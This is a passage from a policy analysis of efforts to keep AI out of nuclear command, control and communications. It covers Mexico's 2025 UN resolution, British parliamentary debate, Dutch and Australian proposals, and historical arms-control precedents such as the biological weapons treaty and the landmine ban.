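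This objection can't explain the British and French votes. The Assembly adopted the general resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. These countries were apparently comfortable with the UN discussing military AI, but not with a resolution about nuclear command. The nuclear subject also reduced support among other countries, and Mexico's resolution received 49 fewer votes than the general one.

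### Russia's argument about timing

Russia opposed both resolutions. Mennesson and Harjani report that it considered Mexico's resolution premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves.

This makes some sense. The nuclear-weapon states know their own systems, and a rule they all reject will not change how those systems work. If the five agreed on what human control requires, other governments would also have something more precise to endorse.

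But the five already had the P5 process for such talks and had made no visible progress there. Under Russia's approach, any one of the five could keep the subject away from the Assembly indefinitely by refusing to discuss it. The approach also leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and all the countries that have no nuclear weapons but would suffer in a nuclear war.

Mexico's resolution did not prevent the five nuclear-weapon states from talking. Paragraph 3 allows discussion in several forums, and an agreement among the five would have been a good response to it.

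### What the abstainers wanted

China's delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft and agreed with its aim of reducing nuclear risk. He objected that it dealt with nuclear command without taking enough account of the nuclear-weapon states' "legitimate concerns". Mexico could hardly have satisfied him by changing a few words, because nuclear command was the subject of the resolution.

India's objections would be easier to meet. Its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position India repeated in February 2026. But he thought that states did not yet share an understanding of the main concepts, and that AI could improve NC3. He also said that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". Mexico could define human control more precisely and acknowledge some benefits of AI without weakening the demand for human control.

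Of the nuclear-armed states, Pakistan came closest to supporting the resolution. It abstained on the whole text, but in the First Committee it voted for both paragraphs that were put to a separate vote. One contains the warning about malfunctions and hallucinations, and the other puts AI in NC3 on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

Pakistan had two objections. Its delegate said that the risks are not limited to NC3, because AI decision support and fully autonomous systems could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This is a good point, because a conventional targeting program outside NC3 could start a crisis between India and Pakistan, and Mexico's resolution would not cover it. The delegate also said that the drafters had overlooked how differently states handle sensitive information about their systems. To meet both objections, the resolution would have to cover more kinds of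 AI while asking governments to reveal less about them.

Changes that won over one group of states could lose the support of another. Egypt already thought the text too weak. It wanted the text to address AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons, and might object if Mexico added praise for AI in early warning to please India or Japan.

### The follow-up in 2026

The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the most obvious place to take the resolution forward, because all five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. The conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, so members produced no common statement on human control.

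The United States, France and Russia voted against a resolution urging them to publish their policies on human control and tell relevant forums about them. All three still did part of what the Assembly had asked, because their reports to the conference restated some form of human control.

This is not good evidence that Mexico changed the three states' behaviour, because all of them had made similar statements before the Assembly adopted the resolution. They also gave few details of how they put their promises into practice, which was the more demanding part of the Assembly's request.

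States discussed AI and nuclear weapons again in Geneva in June, but those talks resulted from the general resolution on military AI. Because Mexico had avoided creating its own process, it had to rely on meetings that other countries had arranged.

The subject was due to return to the First Committee that autumn. The UN General Assembly's provisional timetable gave governments until 15 October to submit drafts and scheduled the Committee's votes on them for 30 October to 6 November. Resolution 80/23 put the item on the agenda for that session only, so the Assembly would have to renew it to keep it on later agendas. The United States had asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years, to avoid repeating "the same contentious votes".

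### What Mexico gained

Mexico's clearest achievement is an agreed text, a General Assembly resolution that governments can quote to any nuclear power that appears to be automating its launch decisions. Before December 2025, the public commitments on human control were mainly national statements and declarations that governments had chosen to endorse. The resolution covers all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so in that respect it is broader than the sentence the United States and China affirmed.

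The resolution also won a valuable majority, with 118 of the UN's 193 members (about 61%) in favor and only nine against. The debate led several nuclear-armed states to explain their positions. The Western powers publicly repeated their promise, and India and Pakistan both said that humans should decide on nuclear use. Mexico can build on these statements because they show that much of the disagreement is about NC3 secrecy, the benefits of AI and the role of the UN.

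Mennesson and Harjani are too generous in crediting the resolution with "institutionalising multilateral dialogue", because the Assembly created no committee, requested no report and guaranteed the subject a place on its agenda for only one more session.

No nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution as a whole, and Mexico did not obtain a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It might be able to get one, because the Assembly convened the TPNW negotiations over the objections of nuclear-armed states, and Mexico's resolution had almost as many supporters as the TPNW does in the Assembly's annual vote.

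A treaty banning AI in NC3 would achieve even less without the nuclear powers than the TPNW has. The TPNW at least forbids its members to host nuclear weapons or help others make them. A ban on AI in NC3 would require nothing of a country that has no NC3, unless the treaty also barred members from hosting parts of another country's system or supplying software for it.

An expert group would be a more modest next step. In the same session, Norway and Brazil persuaded the Assembly to set up a group of 21 specialists on verifying nuclear disarmament. The vote was 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan voted for the proposal in the First Committee. UN officials estimated the cost at about $845,000 over three years, and the United States voted no because of the expense.

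A similar group on NC3 could work out what human control requires at each step, from the first alert to the launch order. This would respond to India's complaint that concepts were unclear and Switzerland's that Mexico had not specified the follow-up work. China might still refuse to take part, since it objected to discussing nuclear command at the UN. The group could start with the launch procedures that governments have already made public, so it would not need secret information to begin.

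## Could Britain or another American ally lead?

Mexico won the votes of 118 governments, but unlike Britain, it had no nuclear command system to put under the rule. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee said the British government should "lead international efforts to achieve a prohibition" on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor has taken up the recommendation.

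### The Lords committee's reasoning

The committee's members included a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that they came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment". The committee spent most of 2023 studying autonomous weapons and heard 35 witnesses, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Nuclear command was a small part of the inquiry, and the recommendation on it is in paragraph 161 of the committee's report.

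In its online summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the UK Parliament committee accepted that AI could make NC3 more effective. But it objected that AI could spur arms races and make states more likely to escalate to nuclear use in a crisis, on purpose or by accident. It also objected that leaders would have less time to decide, that an attacker could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that officials might treat the tool's outputs as facts rather than "statistical correlations".

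A neural network reports a launch when readings resemble the examples its designers labelled as launches. An officer who sees "launch detected" on a screen could easily forget that the software has only found a resemblance.

The evidence for the point about time is weaker. The committee wrote that having less time could cause "increased tensions, miscommunication, and misunderstanding", which is almost exactly what a witness said in a transcript published by UK Parliament. But the witness was discussing military AI in general, and had just said that faster analysis could help decision-makers.

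The House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records the committee's June 2023 session on nuclear weapons. Christopher King, who worked on weapons of mass destruction at the UN's disarmament office, worried about attackers using AI as well as about its use inside NC3. He said an attacker could use it to "spoof, hack or even deepfake" a warning system into reporting a nuclear strike. He thought states should try to negotiate an agreement on AI in NC3 even though they might be unable to verify or enforce it, because a promise by all the nuclear-armed states would build confidence, especially if they also promised not to interfere with one another's command systems.

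The other witness, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, expected AI to spread into nuclear systems regardless of what anyone wanted. He suggested requiring human supervision and backup systems, and banning both AI launches of nuclear weapons and attacks on another state's NC3.

At the end of the session, a member asked each witness for one recommendation to the British government. King wanted Britain to work with the other nuclear-armed states on practical ways to reduce risk, including human control over launch. Johnson wanted clearer guidance on how Britain would develop and use AI in NC3, a request that assumes Britain would use some. Neither recommended a full ban, so the committee went further than both witnesses, but its summary does not explain why a narrower rule would not be enough.

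The committee's chairman, Lord Lisvane, has also described the recommendation in two ways. In remarks reported by Army Technology, he accepted that intelligence gathered with AI might inform leaders but objected to "consigning decisions" to AI, which sounds close to a launch-only rule. He later criticised the government for not committing to "removing AI entirely" from NC3. The two remarks are compatible if he meant to allow AI in intelligence agencies but not in NC3 itself. A government drafting a treaty would need to know whether he meant that.

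Finally, the committee based its case on the risks of "current AI systems", meaning those of 2023. AI has improved a great deal since, so a minister could argue that the recommendation is out of date. That would be a fair reply to concerns about crude errors, but better models can still be hacked, and there are still few nuclear crises to train them on.

### What the government said in reply

The government replied on 21 February 2024 (UK Parliament, *Government response to Proceed with Caution*, 2024). It addressed nuclear command in one short paragraph of the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The government repeated its 2022 promise to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It said it was "actively encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment"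 and would support international dialogue on the strategic risks of AI.

It did not say whether it agreed with a prohibition. Elsewhere in the same document it was much more direct.

| What the committee recommended | How the government answered |
|---|---|
| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in NC3 | Restated human political control; neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition |
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
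| Agree quickly on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons | Called existing humanitarian law effective; supported further talks among government experts |
| Build meaningful human control into any AI-enabled autonomous weapons that Britain deploys | Agreed |

The government was willing to promise a good deal about its own conduct but reluctant to accept new international rules. Even its promise on nuclear weapons, to keep them under "human political control", was the weaker of two it had made in 2022. The stronger one, in a joint paper with France and the United States, was to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. "Human political control" does not cover who prepares the information, so a prime minister could order a nuclear strike after reading a warning that no person had checked and still keep the weaker promise.

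### The fear of a "definition-driven ban"

The argument about definitions concerned conventional weapons, but it helps explain why the government avoided the nuclear recommendation. The committee wanted to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The Ministry of Defence gave several reasons for refusing. It said campaigners tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which it called a threat to British defence interests. It also feared a "definition-driven ban" that would cover systems capable of acting autonomously, even if their operators never allowed them to. It expected hostile states to use legal rules to hold Britain back while ignoring those rules themselves.

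A full ban on AI in NC3 would work the way the ministry feared, because it would need a definition of AI and would prohibit software by type. A neural network that sorted radar tracks for an officer would be illegal even if engineers had made it unable to connect to a launch system. A government that had refused, for this reason, to define autonomous weapons was unlikely to propose such a ban for its most secret network.

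The government had some support for making policy without a definition of autonomous weapons. King told the committee that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had not suffered from leaving nuclear weapons undefined, and that a rigid national definition could later stop a country from joining an international agreement. He still thought each country needed a clear understanding of what it counted as an autonomous weapon. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, was more critical, telling the Lords that making policy without a definition was like making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

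But concern about definitions is a poor reason to reject a treaty on launch decisions. A rule that a human must decide whether to launch needs no definition of AI, and Britain says it already follows that rule. The government also cannot rely on existing law as easily as it did for conventional weapons. Humanitarian law limits whom an army may attack and how, but no treaty requires a nuclear-armed state to keep a human in the loop.

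The government has also supported rules on autonomous weapons without first adopting a definition of its own. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Later that year it agreed that government experts should draft elements of a possible international instrument. It could do the same for nuclear launch.

### British policy since the reply

The Lords debated the committee's report on 19 April 2024. Lisvane said the government should at least lead efforts towards a prohibition, because the consequences could be "apocalyptic", according to Hansard (2024), the official record. No other speaker made the case for a full ban. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member of the committee, wanted human control to remain "an element" in the use of nuclear weapons. Viscount Waverley called for conventions under which nuclear force would never be automated,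 with emergency communication channels between states. The Earl of Erroll thought AI might have spotted a Cold War false alarm sooner than people did, but conceded it might have done the opposite.

The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, treated the subject as one of "autonomous nuclear weapons". He called on all other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control, and did not mention a prohibition. He was blunter about conventional autonomous weapons, saying a quick treaty on them would be "a gift to our adversaries".

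The policy stayed the same after Labour won the general election that July. In February 2025 Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked who was working on AI in NC3 and whether the government had commissioned research into high-risk uses. He told The Canary that a briefing by Alice Saltini had prompted the question and that he was "very, very nervous" about AI in command and control.

Lord Coaker, the new defence minister, replied that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that the government did not discuss the details of nuclear command. In his answer, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he confirmed that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way and repeated the phrase "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The UK Defence Journal added that decision-support tools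 "are increasingly being explored", but Coaker had not said that Britain was exploring them for nuclear command.

Parliament has not pushed very hard. A later UK Parliament report on defence AI left out the ethics of autonomous weapons to avoid duplicating the Lords' work. Baroness Helic pressed ministers on international controls in June 2026, but her concern was cheap autonomous weapons that can spread easily, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (2026).

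Britain's 2025 vote against Mexico's resolution is hard to reconcile with what ministers had told Parliament. Eighteen months earlier, Minto had asked other nuclear states for a promise similar to the one in the resolution. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text said too little about the benefits of AI, but Britain could have raised that objection and still voted in favour.

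In a submission to the UN on military AI in general, the UK Government welcomed the chance to consider uses beyond autonomous weapons. It may have voted against the text on nuclear command because it feared that even a harmless text could become the first step towards a ban, but it has not given that reason.

### What a nuclear-armed leader could offer

Unlike a Mexican promise, a British one could change what engineers are allowed to build. Britain is also unusually well placed to make one, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol, where an enemy would struggle to find it. A prime minister therefore has little reason to fire before incoming missiles land, and less need than an American president for software that saves a minute or two.

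Britain also relies on people to respond if an attack destroys its government, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Each prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do, to be opened only in that event, and a crew would carry out the instructions. Promising never to automate retaliation would therefore not require Britain to give up any capability it is known to have.

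Such a promise would require little of Britain, so it might not impress countries in a different position. Russia and the United States keep many of their missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy, and their officers could reply that Britain was offering to give up something it did not need. France, like Britain, relies mainly on submarines, so it would be a more natural first partner.

Johnson described another objection to going first, raised by critics of a proposed American law on autonomous nuclear launch. They argued that if the United States ruled out AI in advance, Russia and China would have no reason to bargain over it. This worry is reasonable for the United States but less so for Britain. Neither Russia nor China would offer much to keep AI out of the British command system, so Britain would give up little bargaining power by going first.

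Britain's second advantage is that it meets the other four nuclear-weapon states in the P5 process and could bring them a draft. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) proposes that the five quickly agree on a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models, while experts unofficially discuss practical ways to ensure human oversight. The five would have to agree on what counts as high-risk, but that is easier than agreeing on what counts as AI. They could begin with a short list of high-risk systems, such as software that recommends nuclear strikes.

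So far this access has produced little. American diplomats, not British ones, persuaded China to affirm human control in 2024. British ministers say they are encouraging other nuclear states, but neither the 2024 reply nor Minto's speech named one that had changed its position as a result. The *Explanation of vote* (2025) by France, the United Kingdom and the United States called the NPT the foundation for disarmament and said the three governments wanted its 2026 conference to succeed, but the conference failed.

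### Secrecy, dependence and sincerity

If Britain announced that it had removed all AI from its NC3, nobody outside the government could tell whether this was true, or whether the system had contained any AI in the first place. Britain told the First Committee in October 2025 that it would "continue to promote and show transparency" (UK Government, *Statement by the United Kingdom*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with Coaker's refusal to discuss nuclear command. If Britain wants other countries to explain how they keep humans in control, it has to explain some of its own practice too.

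Parliament could help with this. In its 2024 reply, the government said it had given the Lords committee private briefings and would share suitable information about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms". A few members of Parliament with security clearance could examine the command system and report publicly on whether it met a published standard, without revealing how it worked. Their report would probably reassure British voters and allies more than it would reassure Russia.

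Dependence on the United States is a harder problem. Britain makes its own warheads but draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. One of the radars in the American warning network is in Britain. If American engineers added a neural network to that warning system, its output could reach British officers, who could not remove the neural network. Britain would then have to refuse the data or write an exception into its ban. Coaker's statement that the weapons are "operationally independent" is about who can order their use, not where a prime minister's information would come from.

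The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, so a British campaign for a full ban would also mean a public quarrel with the ally that helps to maintain Britain's nuclear forces. But this can't fully explain Britain's vote in 2025, because France builds its own missiles and voted the same way.

States without nuclear weapons have other reasons to doubt Britain. In 2024 it voted against a UN resolution on the effects of nuclear war. Riley gave the government's explanation to the First Committee in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, saying the world already knew the effects would be devastating. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the UN, replied that new research would help governments make better policy, and warned that the vote put Britain's reputation at risk. A government that had supported both that resolution and Mexico's could reasonably suspect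 that Britain was offering human control as a substitute for disarmament.

Britain could reduce that suspicion by supporting a revised version of Mexico's resolution, perhaps in return for a paragraph on the benefits of AI. It could also publish which steps it considers "critical" under its 2022 promise and what a person must do at each one. Neither step would require it to define AI or break with the United States, which makes the same basic promise. Britain has led work on an arms treaty before, on biological weapons. A binding rule on launch decisions would be a much easier place to start than a full ban on AI in NC3.

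### The Netherlands and Australia

American allies without nuclear weapons have fewer secrets to protect. On 24 September 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called on UN members to accept a treaty requiring human control over any use of nuclear weapons (Russell, 2025, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*). He was presenting guidelines that an international commission had written with the Dutch government and a research institute in The Hague. The guidelines also recommended continuous training for people who use military AI and a network of experts to share information and coordinate policy with the UN.

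Schoof proposed a treaty, which would be binding, unlike Mexico's resolution. But his treaty would require human control only over the use of nuclear weapons, while Mexico's resolution covered the whole of NC3. Schoof's version would be easier for the nuclear powers to accept, since most of them already claim to keep humans in control of that decision.

The Americans rejected even this when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same UN session that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Schoof also had little time to pursue the idea, because he led a caretaker government and Dutch voters elected a new parliament five weeks later. The Netherlands did not co-sponsor Mexico's resolution that autumn, but did not vote against it.

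The Dutch do have some access of their own. They belong to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, and are widely believed to host American nuclear bombs. They could ask NATO to endorse human control over launch decisions, which would commit Britain and the United States in one text. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), the briefing that prompted West's question, urges a larger group, the European Union, to lead discussions through the summits on military AI and the NPT.

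Australia's foreign minister has warned the UN Security Council about AI and nuclear weapons, but the most detailed Australian proposal comes from an academic. Emily Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, wants an international code of conduct on launch decisions. According to SBS's *New Australian call for global nuclear launch rules to avoid 'devastating' accident*, states that adopted it would make four commitments:

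- An accountable chain of command would be involved in any launch decision.
- The decision would never rest with one person alone.
- AI would have no part in launch decisions.
- No state would use nuclear weapons unless another had attacked it with them first.

Crawford thinks this could work because many states already follow most of these rules. Her examples only partly support this. China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and she says France requires two people to take part in a launch. But Britain and the United States each give one person the authority to order a launch, and neither has ruled out using nuclear weapons first. To join, both would have to change long-standing policies that have nothing to do with AI, so Crawford's rule on AI would have a better chance by itself.

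Her model is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that the G7 countries began in the 1980s to limit the spread of missiles. It shows that a small group of countries can start without waiting for a UN treaty. However, its members agreed only to restrict their exports, while the code would commit nuclear-armed states to changing how they control their own missiles.

Australia's best source of influence may be Pine Gap, a desert base it runs jointly with the United States. The base relays data from American missile-warning satellites. Australia could privately ask where AI handles that data and whether officers can still check the original readings. The Americans might not answer fully, but Australia has a better claim to an answer than most countries because it hosts part of the system.

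## What earlier arms agreements show about one state leading

Since the 1950s, several arms agreements have each been started by a single government, in some cases one with few or none of the weapons concerned. These agreements help show what Mexico or Britain could achieve on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Collecting signatures was often easier than changing the conduct of states that had or wanted the weapon, or catching those that cheated.

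### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the UN act to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, so many governments opposed his draft resolution that he withdrew it and asked the First Committee to vote on just one modest paragraph, which said that more nuclear-armed states would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. The vote was 37 to 0 with 44 abstentions, the same number as on Mexico's resolution in 2025.

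The Soviet bloc voted in favour, and Western-aligned countries abstained. Aiken's idea threatened US plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies, partly to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. O'Driscoll, in *Ireland*, finds it ironic that Aiken struggled most to persuade the governments ideologically closest to Ireland.

Opposition politicians in Ireland also criticized Aiken, saying that "a tiny country" with no nuclear weapons should leave the subject to the great powers. Russia told Mexico something similar in 2025. Aiken persisted, and the General Assembly adopted Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. The United States changed its position only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, when it overcame the objections of several allies.

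The Irish delegation also made the text easier to accept by avoiding the subject of nuclear sharing. Ronan's *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961) describes the bargain in an early Irish draft, under which nuclear powers would not give the weapons away and other countries would not accept or make them. The Assembly adopted the final version unanimously on 4 December 1961. A junior member of the delegation wrote in a recollection for the Irish Times, *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, that this meant no government had reservations. But according to the Wilson Center, Ireland used acclamation to get around French objections, so the agreement was probably less complete than it looked.

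Ireland then stepped back, and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Governments signed it in 1968, ten years after Aiken's first attempt. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspections under the treaty did not detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to give them much wider access.

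Mexico can take some encouragement from this. A small state kept a subject on the agenda for years, and a change of government in Washington turned a weak vote into a strong one. But Mexico is asking the nuclear powers to restrict themselves, whereas Aiken's rule mainly restricted other countries, which the nuclear powers wanted. The Soviet Union, for example, was especially afraid of West Germany getting nuclear weapons.

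### Britain, the United States and biological weapons

The treaty banning biological weapons is the best precedent for British leadership. Britain had been pressing for new rules since July 1968, a minister told the Lords (Hansard, *Chemical Warfare Proposed Convention*). Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, introduced a draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare.

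Britain's draft treaty covered biological weapons but not chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together and warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. It argued that chemical weapons were a harder problem than biological ones because armies had used them in modern war, and many states kept them to deter an attack and would want reliable proof that others were disarming.

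For months the British draft had little support. In November 1969 Nixon said that only Canada had backed it. On 25 November he announced that the United States was giving up all methods of biological warfare, whatever other countries did, and would limit its research to defence. Nixon (1969) also endorsed the draft's principles but wanted to clarify some of its provisions. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and would not make any.

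The Soviet Union held out for another 16 months. In March 1971 it accepted a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins, and that August it submitted a draft identical to the American one. The General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to 0, and it opened for signature in April 1972, less than three years after Mulley's speech. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate, but passed its own law against biological weapons. China called the treaty a "sham". Both countries joined in 1984.

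The American renunciation probably helped more than the British draft, because the United States had a large programme to give up. But it was a fairly small sacrifice. *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, a commentary in Arab News, says the US military considered the weapons ineffective. American commanders now describe AI as integral to the work of US Strategic Command, so a president who gave up AI throughout NC3 would face far more resistance than Nixon did. Giving up automated launch, which no American commander is known to want, would be more like Nixon's decision.

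### How the Soviet Union cheated

The biological weapons treaty did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but no proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

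Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, said after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret despite Nixon's renunciation. The United States had no way to prove otherwise, and Britain would have the same difficulty proving that it was keeping a promise to exclude AI from nuclear weapons decisions.

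Nixon could not fully control his own officials. In 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed under his orders. An Arab News commentary blames Nixon for leaving the follow-up to the Defense Department without effective White House control. It also accuses both the United States and the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. This makes the two countries sound more alike than they were, because the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

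A secret neural network would be harder to discover than a secret germ factory. Software can't leak and kill people nearby, as germs can, so outsiders would depend almost entirely on a defector like Pasechnik to reveal it. A false alarm might also expose the network, but a ban is supposed to prevent such accidents.

Britain's decision to take the easier problem first has worked out better. The narrower treaty didn't prevent a wider one, although that took another two decades. In 1993 governments agreed to ban chemical weapons, in a treaty that does have inspections. A government drafting a rule on nuclear command could likewise ban automated launch now and leave missile-warning software for later.

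### Blinding lasers

Sweden's campaign against blinding lasers is an even closer precedent for a rule on automated launch, because states banned the weapon before any army had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military specialists to study what the lasers would do to soldiers' eyes. The United States, which was developing laser weapons, at first opposed a ban.

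In September 1995 the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. States meeting in Vienna adopted a ban the following month. China joined in 1998, though a Chinese company had recently offered a portable blinding laser for sale. The United States joined in 2009, the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so.

The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, even though these can blind someone by accident. A rule on nuclear command could likewise prohibit any system designed to launch weapons without a human decision and allow other software. This precedent doesn't support a full ban on AI in nuclear command, which would be like banning all military lasers.

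The laser treaty has no inspections either, but a soldier with burned retinas would be evidence of a breach. An automated launch system would leave no such evidence until it fired. Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. A leader who feared a surprise attack might think that giving up automatic retaliation was a much greater loss.

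### Treaties that started without the great powers

Mexico has already led one campaign that changed the legal duties of the nuclear powers. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Mexico and four other Latin American governments announced they would work towards a zone free of nuclear weapons. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967. Its members may not make, acquire or host nuclear weapons.

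The two countries that mattered most, Argentina and Brazil, did not fully accept the treaty until 1994. By then both had secretly developed the ability to enrich uranium, which they disclosed in the 1980s. They joined after civilian governments replaced military ones and the two countries began inspecting each other's nuclear sites. The treaty gave them something to join, but their reconciliation probably did more to change their minds. Cuba was the last country in the region to ratify, in 2002.

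A protocol to the treaty is more relevant to AI. Under it, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone. All five had ratified it by 1979, some with conditions. Mexico could copy this design, with a treaty for states that have no nuclear weapons and a separate protocol in which nuclear-armed states promise that a human will make every launch decision.

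The comparison with Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone has limits. The Latin American states first gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers gave up little by promising not to use such weapons against them. States without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would have less to offer in return for a promise about AI.

Canada led a similar campaign against anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996, talks that required consensus produced only weak restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised diplomats at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Supporters of the ban negotiated outside the UN's consensus bodies, so no single country could block them. They finished the treaty by the deadline and 122 states signed it, but the United States, Russia, China, India and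 Pakistan did not.

This treaty changed a lot even without those five. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States hardly used such mines for three decades, although it agreed to supply some to Ukraine in 2024. But the ban was most secure where governments felt little need for the weapon. Russia has laid such mines in Ukraine on a huge scale, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

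Breaches were fairly easy to find, because mines injure people and researchers can photograph them. For example, after journalists and human rights groups reported it, Yemen admitted in 2013 that some of its troops had laid mines in 2011.

Axworthy's method depended on getting many countries to join, since each new member had mines to destroy or at least gave up the option of buying some. A ban on AI in NC3 might get its first 122 signatures entirely from countries that had nothing to remove. Austria had this problem with nuclear weapons. In December 2014 it pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on them, and more than 120 states eventually joined the pledge. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) followed in July 2017. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the negotiations, and it voted against the treaty.

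None of the nine nuclear-armed states is known to have removed any weapons because of the TPNW, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2017. Of these cases, the TPNW is the best guide to what a treaty on nuclear command would achieve if only non-nuclear states joined it. But Austria wanted the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, while a launch-only rule would hold them to something that seven of the nine already promise or endorse, so they would find it harder to explain a refusal.

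### The matching withdrawals of 1991

The largest of these reductions came from announcements by each side, without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear missiles and artillery shells from foreign bases and destroy them. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar steps. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

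NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service. They moved quickly partly because the pledges were informal. Toda Peace Institute's *Cooperative Security, Arms Control and Disarmament Policy Brief No.21* counts these pledges among the measures a government can take without its legislature's approval. NTI's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* says Moscow would have preferred a negotiated agreement but took the chance to reduce the number of American weapons in Europe, which it had long wanted to do. Bush was worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal.

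Because the pledges were informal, nobody could confirm how fully Russia had carried them out. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) gives estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 that range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, a gap almost twice the number of tactical weapons the United States then had overseas. The United States finished destroying its share in 2003. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to several types of weapon. A Russian general gave some percentages in 2007, but outsiders could not check them.

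Matching pledges are an attractive way to set a rule on launch decisions. The American and Chinese presidents made a small pair in 2024, and Russia could add its own without negotiating a treaty. But Bush and Gorbachev were withdrawing physical weapons from ships and foreign bases, where sailors and host governments would notice any that stayed. Each also expected to gain something from the other's withdrawal.

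The same method did not work when New START expired in February 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for another year. The Antiwar.com article *State Department Official* reports that Washington did not accept. Russia's foreign minister then said Moscow would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but a senior American official said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement". An offer to match limits achieves little if the other government prefers not to be bound by them.

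### How a public promise can become law

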